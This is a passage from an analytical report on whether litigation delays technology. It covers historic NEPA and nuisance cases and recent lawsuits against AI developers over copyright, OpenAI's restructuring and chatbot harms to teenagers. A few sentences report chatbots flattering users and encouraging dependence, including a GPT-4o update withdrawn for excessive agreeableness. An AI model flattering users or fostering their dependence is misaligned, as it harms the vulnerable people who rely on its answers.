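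In February 1985, the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on the Tulelake test in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. NIH's scientific advisers had backed the test by 19 votes to none, but the minutes of their meeting contained only one sentence on whether the bacteria might spread, taken almost word for word from the researchers' proposal. The judges treated the lack of a proper study as an irreparable injury in itself, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that damage was likely, and the court did not find that the test was dangerous. The judges also lifted a wider ban that Sirica had placed on NIH approval of all other releases.

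By then Lindow also needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted more data. The EPA gave permission in May 1986, but the university delayed the test again to reassure local residents, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bacterium Test Delayed* reports. On 4 August a California judge ordered a temporary halt under state environmental law. The university then agreed to another review, which its lawyer said would add no delay because the halt had already pushed the test into the next growing season (the Los Angeles Times' *UC Agrees to Delay Landmark Trial of Engineered Bacteria* (1986)). Lindow planted his potatoes on 29 April 1987, about three and a half years after the original date.

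The courts caused only part of that delay. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, had almost identical bacteria and also applied for permission in 1983. The injunction covered only research with NIH funding, but NIH's director held back the company's application until the suit was over. The company turned to the EPA, and EPA (1985) announced its permits that November. Rifkin's foundation sued again and lost when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) that the EPA had complied with the law on pesticides. Even so, the company first sprayed its bacteria on 24 April 1987, only five days before Lindow's planting.

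*Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) attributes the company's delay to repeated lawsuits, agencies that had not decided how to regulate such tests, local opposition, and the company's putting the bacteria into trees on its roof prematurely. The injunction did not cover the company, yet it started in the same week as Lindow, so the injunction probably explains only part of his delay. The litigation as a whole may explain more, because it made officials cautious and alarmed the public.

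Most of the surrounding research continued. Lindow and the company both used chemicals or radiation, methods that were largely unregulated, to make frost-resistant bacteria that they tested outdoors. Mycogen, a San Diego firm, killed its engineered bacteria before spraying them. *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, which Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1988, lists outdoor tests of engineered tobacco in North Carolina and of an engineered rabies vaccine in Argentina, both in 1986. But a research director told Baskin that "more than a handful" of companies had stopped working on engineered microbes, though a trade association's survey of its members was inconclusive.

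Scientists also used some of the delay well. Lindow conceded that the suit had made researchers look harder at environmental effects and that they had learned "a lot" about risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reported that the first two tests produced no apparent problems and that the next ones attracted little attention from the press or the groups that had sued.

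### Nuclear licensing after Calvert Cliffs

The Calvert Cliffs case delayed far more projects, even without an injunction. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed nuclear plants first for construction and then for operation. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, challenged the rules that the AEC had written to comply with NEPA. Those rules let a licensing board ignore environmental effects unless somebody raised them, and nobody could raise most of them at hearings announced before March 1971. On 23 July 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*, the D.C. Circuit held that this reading of NEPA "makes a mockery of the Act" and sent the rules back to the AEC for rewriting.

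The AEC decided not to appeal and had to redo its reviews. Its head of regulation, Harold Price, told the commissioners that the ruling affected 60 cases covering 83 reactors, according to *Environmental Law and Litigation*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over licensing. Price hoped to limit the delays to six months by hiring 60 technical staff, while others expected up to a year. The history calls the result "an involuntary licensing moratorium" and puts much of the blame on the AEC, which would probably have lost less time if it had complied fully with NEPA from the start.

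Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*, attributes a 17-month halt in major licensing, ending in May 1972, to the ruling. But that halt would have begun in about December 1970, seven months before the judges decided the case. The ruling can therefore account for at most ten months of it, although the pending lawsuit may have made the AEC hesitate earlier. The new reviews also lengthened later projects. By 1973, an environmental review for a new construction permit took almost ten months on average.

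Construction continued in the meantime. The AEC ordered partial suspensions at a few sites but no general halt, the magazine Resources reported at the time. In November 1971 the AEC even allowed work to continue at Calvert Cliffs, because stopping would have been very expensive. When opponents of another plant asked the D.C. Circuit to halt construction during the review, the court denied their motion as premature (*Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, 1972).

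Environmental reviews could delay nearly finished plants more, because the review might be the last thing the owner was waiting for. At the Quad Cities station in Illinois, the AEC had issued an interim licence to run at up to half power without first writing an impact statement. In *Izaak Walton League of Am. v. Schlesinger* (1971), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended that licence. If a plant was still years from completion, the review could take place during construction and might cause no delay at all.

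Licensing resumed in 1972. By the end of 1973 the United States had 199 nuclear plants in operation, under construction or on order, and the first Calvert Cliffs reactor began commercial operation in 1975.

### Engineered alfalfa, 2007 to 2011

Monsanto engineered alfalfa, a crop grown mostly for hay, to survive the company's weedkiller Roundup. In June 2005 the US Department of Agriculture allowed farmers to plant the engineered crop without restriction, after only a short environmental assessment. Geertson Seed Farms, which grew conventional alfalfa seed, sued in February 2006 with other growers and environmental groups. They feared that bees would carry the engineered gene into ordinary alfalfa.

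A federal judge in California held in February 2007 that the department should have written a full impact statement. He stopped seed sales on 12 March and nearly all new planting after 30 March. In May he extended the ban until the department had finished its statement, and he cancelled the 2005 approval. Farmers had already sown more than 200,000 acres, and he let them keep harvesting under certain conditions.

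On 21 June 2010, in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, the US Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the judge had gone too far. A plaintiff who proves a breach of NEPA must still meet the ordinary requirements for an injunction, including showing irreparable harm. The justices also objected that the ban prevented the department from allowing limited planting, with safeguards, while it completed its study.

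Planting remained illegal after Monsanto's Supreme Court victory because the company had not asked the justices to restore the 2005 approval. The department approved the crop again on 27 January 2011, seven months after the decision and three years and ten months after planting stopped. Farmers spent most of that period waiting for the department to write its statement. Opponents challenged the second approval too, and an appeal court upheld it in 2013.

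A similar dispute over engineered sugar beet ended much faster. A judge cancelled the crop's approval in August 2010, but in February 2011 the department allowed planting under certain conditions, in time for spring. A lawsuit causes much less delay when the agency can quickly fix the approval.

### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider until scientists had done more to establish its safety. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could turn ordinary matter into more strangelets. CERN, the European physics organisation, had built the collider, and the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost.

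In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008. She held that the United States provided too little of the collider's funding and had too little control over it to make it a major federal action, so NEPA did not apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010 for a different reason. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing, and that the US government's failure to write an impact statement could not cause the Earth's destruction.

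The suit did not delay the collider. CERN sent the first protons around the ring on 10 September 2008, while the case was pending. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged the machine and put it out of use for 14 months.

Neither court decided whether the collider was safe. The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that judges in such cases could do more without settling the physics, by asking whether the people who assessed the danger had an interest in the answer or whether their calculations depended on untested theory. No court in the collider case reached those questions, but judges could usefully ask them of an AI developer that assesses its own models.

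### Conditions for a court-made delay

All three successful suits involved projects that legally required federal approval. The bacteria and alfalfa plaintiffs challenged the approval, while the Calvert Cliffs plaintiffs challenged the rules under which the AEC granted its licences. In the bacteria case, the university argued that a judge could not bind it because NEPA applies only to federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit answered that the university could not lawfully go ahead without a valid approval from NIH, so a judge could stop the university as well. But Sirica had refused to block NIH's reviews of experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily.

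AI developers are in much the same position as those companies, since they do not need a federal licence to train a model. If a judge struck down a voluntary government review, the developer could carry on without it. But a mandatory licence would give opponents an official decision to challenge, and a judge who cancelled the licence would stop training without having to decide how dangerous the model was. Developers who oppose licensing may have this risk in mind, as well as the cost of the licence.

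Data centres already come closer to meeting this condition. They may need permits for construction, water or gas turbines, and opponents can challenge those permits. The NAACP has already sued xAI over pollution. A successful challenge could delay a new cluster of chips and therefore the pretraining planned for it, but the developer would still have its existing clusters and might rent chips elsewhere.

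The successful plaintiffs could also point to an omission. A congressional report had described releases of engineered organisms as a "low probability, high consequence risk", much as many people now describe AI. Rifkin won without proving that the probability was high, because NIH had a duty to study the spread of the bacteria and had not done so. Florida and the nonprofits have no comparable duty to rely on. California's law on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, but it punishes violations with fines and does not require anyone's approval for training. Under nuisance or consumer law, the plaintiffs have to argue about the danger or the deception itself.

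A NEPA suit like Rifkin's would probably be harder to win now than in 1984, even if the agency had clearly left something out of its environmental review. The alfalfa ruling ended the presumption that a breach of NEPA calls for an injunction. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental study has to cover.

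Each project also involved physical work, such as building a reactor or sowing a field, that could not be done in secret and that outsiders could know about in advance. NIH had announced the purpose and location of the Tulelake test in the government's official journal, so Sirica could act before the start date. AI developers do not have to announce when a training run begins, and satellite photographs can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are doing.

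The growing season also lengthened the delay. In August 1986 a California judge ordered a temporary halt that was due to last less than three weeks, until the next hearing, but Lindow lost the rest of the year because crops are seasonal. A three-week halt to AI training would delay a developer by about three weeks, or less if staff used the time to fix faults or prepare data. The delay could be longer if the developer had promised the chips to another project, but a chip schedule is far easier to change than a growing season.

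Finally, the agencies spread the delay beyond the parties to the case. NIH's director held back private applications that the injunction did not cover, and the AEC applied one court ruling about its rules to dozens of plants. No agency has a similar role in AI training, so if a judge stopped OpenAI, no official would have the duty, or any obvious power, to hold back Anthropic or Google.

### Limits of the comparison

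Supporters of the halt suits could object that NEPA cases are a poor comparison, because a public nuisance claim does not depend on a government approval and courts have used nuisance law to stop private companies. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical waste site and made the company dig up the waste, even though state regulators had approved the site and the worst harm the village feared had not yet happened. Of the cases discussed here, this is the best precedent for the AI plaintiffs, because it involved a private business, a future danger and a complete halt.

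However, the village's evidence was much more specific than theirs. The site lay above an old coal mine, and experts could explain how the ground might sink and let particular chemicals escape into soil and water. The court found that serious harm was highly probable. Plaintiffs suing AI developers could offer similar evidence about break-ins by AI agents, but probably not about human extinction.

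Judges also hesitate to close a valuable business even when it is causing harm. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that dust and vibration from a cement plant were a nuisance to its neighbours. But the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, so the court let it keep operating on the condition that the company paid $185,000 in permanent damages. A frontier developer is worth far more than a cement plant, and a judge might well prefer to award damages than to order it to stop work.

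The comparison's most serious weakness is that the successful suits mostly delayed the use of a technology, not the research behind it. Lindow's team kept working in greenhouses, utilities kept building reactors, and the alfalfa ban did not stop Monsanto from breeding other crops. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on release that still allowed training and internal deployment. The cases are therefore decent evidence that courts can delay a product, but much weaker evidence that they can slow a field.

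These four cases are also famous, and lawsuits with dramatic outcomes are more likely to become famous. They therefore probably make litigation seem to delay technology more often than it does. A fair estimate of how often this happens would have to include the many suits that ended quickly and had no lasting effect.

On balance, the 2026 suits seeking a halt lack most of what made the earlier suits work. Plaintiffs who wanted a delay like those of 1971 or 2007 would do better to challenge a data centre permit, or to wait for governments to introduce a licence and then challenge it.

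### How liability affects research

Litigation can also change what companies research by making them pay for harm. The effect depends on the size of the expected payments. Suppose a product would earn $100 million before claims, the company expects to pay $20 million in claims, and $5 million of safety research would halve those claims. The research raises profit from $80 million to $85 million, so the company does it. If expected claims were instead $300 million, the company would lose $55 million even after the same research halved them, and it would probably abandon the product.

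In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers whose industries had different product liability insurance costs relative to sales. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research spending and more new products, but at very high levels they went with less of both. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%.

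The link was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies redesigning their products to avoid claims over defective design. However, the study measured total research spending, only part of which goes to safety. Industries that innovate quickly may also attract more lawsuits, and a comparison between industries cannot fully rule this out. If the result carries over to AI, moderate liability could make developers spend more on research and would not necessarily slow them down.

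Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case of very high liability in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Vitek, a small company that made Teflon-coated jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of the implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money and had supplied the raw Teflon, only a few cents' worth per implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent far more on legal costs than it had earned from the sales. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon made other suppliers nervous, and several large chemical companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

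Galasso and Luo used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in implant patenting after 1990 with the change for other medical devices. Those devices faced similar conditions but did not depend on the same suppliers. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the other devices. Patents on the polymers used in implants did not fall significantly, so the suppliers kept innovating. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected suppliers of implant materials from most liability claims over implants.

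This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between industries, because the lawsuits began with the failure of one company's product. But it covers only one shock in one industry, and patents are an imperfect measure of innovation. They would be an especially poor measure for AI, where developers keep many of their methods secret.

Other work by the same economists supports the positive side of the curve. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that inventors produced fewer medical device patents in states that limited doctors' liability, presumably because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) found that companies produced more patents and products for reducing radiation doses after publicity in 2009 about CT scanners that had given patients too much radiation. The companies were responding to public fear, with or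 without lawsuits, but their response suggests that manufacturers can redirect research towards safety when customers demand it.

AI developers also depend on suppliers, including chip makers, cloud companies and data sellers. Most of these suppliers are unlikely to withdraw as DuPont did. DuPont could abandon implants because they brought in almost nothing, whereas AI developers are among the most valuable customers of the leading chip makers and cloud companies. Insurers are more like DuPont, because AI is a small part of their business, the possible claims are very large, and they can exclude those claims from a policy. The largest developers could set aside money to cover the risk, but smaller companies that build products on their models might not be able to, and those products could disappear first.

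## Damages suits, settlements and changes to products

Most lawsuits against AI developers ask for money, and they could slow development even if no court orders a developer to stop. A large payment might leave the company with less to spend on chips, and a court might make it give up training data or even destroy a model. Long before judgment, a case takes up staff time and may make investors cautious. *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, is the best test so far because it led to both a ruling on training and a very large payment.

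### The authors' case against Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in a federal court in California on 19 August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, mostly from two online collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies.

Anthropic's defence was fair use, a rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts are more likely to accept it if the copy serves a new purpose and does not replace sales of the original. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, explains that Judge William Alsup ruled on each use of the books separately in June 2025. He held that training Claude was fair use and compared it to a person reading books and learning from their themes and style. Scanning books that Anthropic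 owned was also fair use, because it only changed their format. But he rejected the defence for keeping pirated books in a permanent library, since Anthropic could have bought them. He did not decide whether a company may pirate a book only to train on it.

Anthropic could go on training models on books it had acquired lawfully, which mattered most for development, but it still faced a trial over the pirated library. US law lets copyright owners claim statutory damages without proving loss. These are usually at least $750 per work, and can reach $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. On 17 July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners. The maximum for seven million books would have been about $1 trillion, but many of those books did not qualify. The final list had 482,460 works, which put the range at about $362 million to $72 billion.

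Anthropic asked Alsup to suspend the case while it appealed against the class decision. In its motion, Anthropic (2025) warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages and said that it might have to settle however strong its defence was. Its finance chief told the court that the company had raised $15 billion and expected a loss in 2025 on revenue of no more than $5 billion, PPC Land reports. He also thought it "very unlikely" that Anthropic could get an appeal bond for the full amount. A defendant that loses at trial usually needs such a bond to put off paying while it appeals, so Anthropic could have run out of money before a higher court decided whether it owed damages.

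The two sides settled in August 2025, about three months before the trial date. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion in four instalments. The first $300 million fell due within days of the judge's preliminary approval in September 2025, and another $300 million is due within days of final approval. Two payments of $450 million are due within one and two years of the preliminary approval. Anthropic must make these two payments early if it has a later funding round of at least $5 billion or a very large stock market listing, so it would pay early only if it had just received far more money than it owes.

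Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Two groups of lawyers soon appealed over fees, and a dissatisfied class member also appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). These appeals could delay payments to authors, but Anthropic must keep paying into the fund in the meantime.

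The settlement took little data from Anthropic. The company must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, but it may keep its scans of printed books. It also stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on files from the two pirate collections. If so, destroying them does not affect its products. Anthropic may have to keep the files for longer, because the agreement exempts material the company has a legal duty to preserve. Authors and publishers who left the settlement are still suing, according to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), and the files would be evidence in their cases.

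### How much $1.5 billion costs a developer

A company's run rate is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a Reuters report that relied on one unnamed source. The settlement therefore cost Anthropic this many days of revenue:

- End of 2025: $1.5 billion ÷ $9 billion × 365 = about 61 days
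- July 2026: $1.5 billion ÷ $65 billion × 365 = about 8 days

Neither figure measures delay. A run rate is not cash in hand, and an AI developer must spend much of its revenue on computing power. The eight-day figure also depends on a number that Anthropic has not confirmed. When the company agreed to pay in August 2025, the settlement equalled at least 30% of the revenue it expected for the whole year, or about 110 days' worth, so the burden looked heavier then than either calculation suggests.

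Even so, the payment probably did not delay training for long, if at all. Anthropic initially owed only $300 million, and in September 2025 it announced a funding round of $13 billion, almost nine times the entire settlement. A company that can raise this much can pay for a settlement by selling slightly more of its shares instead of cutting its chip budget.

A verdict might have cost Anthropic far more than the settlement did. Even a tenth of the $72 billion maximum would have exceeded the company's expected revenue for 2025. The risk of bankruptcy led Anthropic to settle, and the plaintiffs had good reason to accept, since they would have struggled to collect from a bankrupt defendant. A damages suit can therefore threaten a developer's survival for months and still end in a payment that barely affects its research.

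A small company may close before a court rules on the suit against it. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up with an AI tool for legal research, in May 2020. Ross closed in January 2021 and said that the suit had left it unable to raise more money. A judge rejected its fair-use defence four years later, and an appeals court has since upheld that decision. Sher Tremonte doubts that start-ups can afford to license training data, and cites a deal between OpenAI and the owner of the Wall Street Journal worth over $250 million. Copyright suits may therefore drive out some of the smaller companies behind the frontier without slowing development at the frontier.

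### Staff time

The authors' lawyers had spent about 22,500 hours on the Bartz case by December 2025 and expected the total to reach 34,400, roughly 17 years of full-time work for one lawyer. They valued that total at $27 million. Anthropic has not published its own legal costs, but if they were three times as high, they would be only about 5% of the settlement.

Lawyers can do most of this work, but engineers have to find documents, explain systems and give evidence. In the New York Times' suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Complying with these orders took engineering time. But the people who manage stored conversations mostly don't train models, and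 OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, while the preservation order was in force.

Senior staff are harder to replace. A chief scientist who spends a week preparing to testify loses a week of research, and the number of hours lost doesn't measure how much that research would have contributed. The resulting delay is unlikely to be nearly as long as the lawsuit, though, because a company with thousands of employees can keep training models while a few of them are in court.

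### Investors and Musk v. OpenAI

TechNet, a technology industry group, and others supported Anthropic's appeal of the class decision. TechNet (2025) told the appeals court that allowing such classes "will chill investment in American AI companies". Anthropic's funding round is only a weak test of this claim, because the company announced it a week after news of the settlement, when the danger from the lawsuit had largely passed.

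Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI tests the claim better. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose for profit. He asked a federal court to remove both men and end OpenAI's reorganisation as a profit-making company. He also wanted OpenAI and its partner Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Investors had good reason to worry about a claim of this size, especially as it challenged the legal basis of the shares they were buying.

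In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk a preliminary injunction against the reorganisation. She found that he had not shown he was likely to win, but offered an early trial. The injunction would not have stopped OpenAI from training models, but it could have reduced the money available for chips, because SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had reserved the right to invest less if the reorganisation was not finished by the end of 2025. OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October of that year.

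The three-week trial began in late April 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. According to DW, the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued too late was a question of fact.

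In March 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. The lawsuit did not keep investors away, though they might have paid more without it. They may have thought Musk's case was weak, so the round is limited evidence of how they would react to a suit that seemed likely to succeed.

Musk's suit may have influenced OpenAI in other ways. In May 2025 the company dropped a plan, which Musk had attacked, to end its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk's lawsuit drew attention to the plan, but the attorneys general had the power to block it.

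### Orders to destroy a model

Losing a model could hurt a developer more than a fine would. US copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment used to make them. In December 2023, The New York Times asked a federal court to make OpenAI destroy any models that incorporated its articles. In the Bartz case, an author objected to the settlement because it left Anthropic's models intact. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection, ruling that destroying the models went beyond the settlement, so she did not decide whether a court could order it after a trial.

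The owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs made a similar request on 23 October 2026. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) reports that they accuse Anthropic of copying lyrics to train Claude and want it to destroy unauthorised copies, including any in its "model weights", the numbers a model learns in training. They also ask for $48.6 million, which Anthropic would earn in about six and a half hours at the reported July run rate. The request about weights is much more serious for Anthropic than the request for money.

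To win, the Presley owners would probably have to prove that the weights contain copies of the songs. Two European courts disagreed on this question within a week in November 2025. A London judge held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. Neither decision binds an American judge, but the German reasoning fits the Presley claim better, because lyrics are short, widely repeated online and easy for a model to memorise.

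American regulators have gotten companies to delete models before. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' photos. Those models were worth far less than Claude. A judge who found infringement by a frontier developer would probably first consider milder remedies, such as ordering it to pay a royalty or filter its model's answers.

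The delay from a destruction order would depend on which model it covered. The Bartz case took 23 months from filing to final approval of the settlement. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best model when the authors sued, nine months before the case ended. Destroying a retired model would not delay development. An order against the newest model would be far more damaging, because the company would have to train a replacement without the disputed material. If that took three months and used the chips reserved for the next model, the next model would also be about three months late. The company would still have its research, code and lawful data. However, developers sometimes train a newer model on an older one's answers, and a judge could face the difficult question of whether the infringement carried over.

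### The music publishers and the New York Times

Concord and other music publishers had already tried to restrict Anthropic's training. They sued in October 2023 and asked for a preliminary injunction. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its filters, which were meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, and to apply similar ones to future models. In March Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar the company from training new models on the lyrics, finding that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm.

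Fox Rothschild now counts at least six pending suits against Anthropic over musical compositions in the same federal district, including a second by the Concord group that covers more than 20,000 works. At $150,000 each, damages for 20,000 works would total $3 billion, or about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue at the July run rate. At one hearing, Lee called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the outputs in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A ruling that training on lyrics is not fair use would matter more than the damages, because other copyright owners could use the same reasoning.

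A federal court in New York is handling the Times' case together with similar suits against OpenAI and other developers. The Justice Department submitted a letter on whether developers have to pay for training material. Weld (2026) reports in *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter* that several Democratic lawmakers then complained to the US Attorney General that the department had not followed proper procedure. The department's opinion may influence the judge but is not binding. Nearly three years after the Times sued, the litigation has not forced OpenAI to withdraw a model.

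### Suits beside release dates

The table sets court events from 2023 to 2025 beside the defendant's releases of general-purpose models. It leaves out minor updates and specialised models. Raine, the last case listed, concerns a teenager's suicide.

| Case and defendant | Court event | Last release before | Next release after | Days from event to next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concord v. Anthropic | Filed, 18 October 2023 | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | Claude 2.1, 21 November 2023 | 34 |
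| New York Times v. OpenAI | Filed, 27 December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 138 |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Filed in federal court, 5 August 2024 | GPT-4o mini, 18 July 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 38 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Filed, 19 August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 64 |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Injunction refused, 4 March 2025 | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 41 |
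| Concord v. Anthropic | Injunction refused, 25 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | 58 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair-use ruling, 23 June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 43 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Class allowed, 17 July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 19 |
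| Bartz v. Anthropic | Settlement filed, 5 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 24 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Filed, 26 August 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | 78 |

No unusually long gap between releases followed any of these events. The longest came after the Times sued, but OpenAI had taken even longer to make its previous step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's main releases came closer together during the Bartz case, going from about four months apart in 2024 to about two months apart by the autumn of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three weeks after Alsup's ruling exposed the company to a possible trillion dollars in damages.

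The release dates are good evidence that these suits did not cause a long halt. They cannot rule out a shorter delay, because nobody knows when the companies would have released the models without the suits. Anthropic's intervals between releases ranged from 55 to 133 days, so a delay of two or three weeks would not stand out. Developers also start work on a model months before releasing it, so a suit's effect might not appear until one or two models later.

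### Changes to chatbots after suits over harm to users

Suits over harm to users have influenced products more clearly, although companies seldom say that a lawsuit caused a change. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which is not a frontier developer, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. He had become attached to a chatbot on the company's service, Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced new protections for minors, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of her claims to continue, and in October the company said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

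That age limit was a drastic change for a service popular with teenagers. The company attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators, not to Garcia's suit. But her suit had prompted many of those reports, so it may have influenced the decision indirectly. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. OpenAI published its plans for parental controls the same day. It said it had intended to wait until after its next major update, but was saying more now because of recent "heartbreaking cases". OpenAI thus came close to admitting that the Raines' case, or the publicity around it, changed its timing. The controls became available to parents on 29 September. OpenAI might well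 have introduced them anyway, but probably not so soon.

Other changes that followed the Raine suit had a much weaker connection to it. In September 2025 Altman announced a system to estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into chatbots and children five days earlier, and Matthew Raine and Garcia testified to the US Senate on the day of his announcement. In October Altman said that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December, but OpenAI later postponed this feature to improve its age estimates first. The suits over teenagers gave OpenAI an obvious reason to be careful about such a feature, but it would have had reason to be careful even without them, because its system may mistake a child for an adult.

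In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Raines and other plaintiffs had blamed the model for flattering users and encouraging dependence, but OpenAI had already tried to withdraw it when GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. The company restored GPT-4o within days because users complained. When it removed the model in February, it said that very few people still chose it. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep GPT-4o, but the earlier attempt suggests that OpenAI would eventually have withdrawn it anyway.

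OpenAI had also withdrawn an update to the same model, GPT-4o, without being sued. It did so within days in April 2025 because the update made the model too eager to agree with users. Public embarrassment can therefore change a product before a defendant would usually have to answer a complaint.

More private suits followed the Raines'. Many of those against OpenAI are now in a coordinated California proceeding, in which one judge manages similar cases together. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation working with other lawyers, had filed a dozen complaints before it added four in October 2026. Coordination can save the defendant some work, because its staff may have to hand over documents and testify only once. It can also increase the pressure to settle, because a bad result in an early trial would affect the value of all the remaining cases.

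OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The release followed a year of lawsuits, but regulators and parents had also asked for such protections. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the incidents in the eight states' October complaints may all predate this version. The states reply that the new version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until those protections worked.

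These changes affected who could use a chatbot and how it answered, and some required research. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it train ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. This work fits the earlier studies in which moderate liability pushed companies towards safer products. The work also used staff and computing power that could have gone into making models more capable, though probably only a small share of either.

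A settlement with the states would probably bring more changes of the same kind. Meta's settlement in August 2026 cost $18 billion and required the company to add protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, since it would otherwise be at a disadvantage. OpenAI could accept terms like these and keep training new models. The states might accept them too, because their evidence about children is much stronger than their evidence about self-improving AI.

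## Voluntary pauses and how much time they cost

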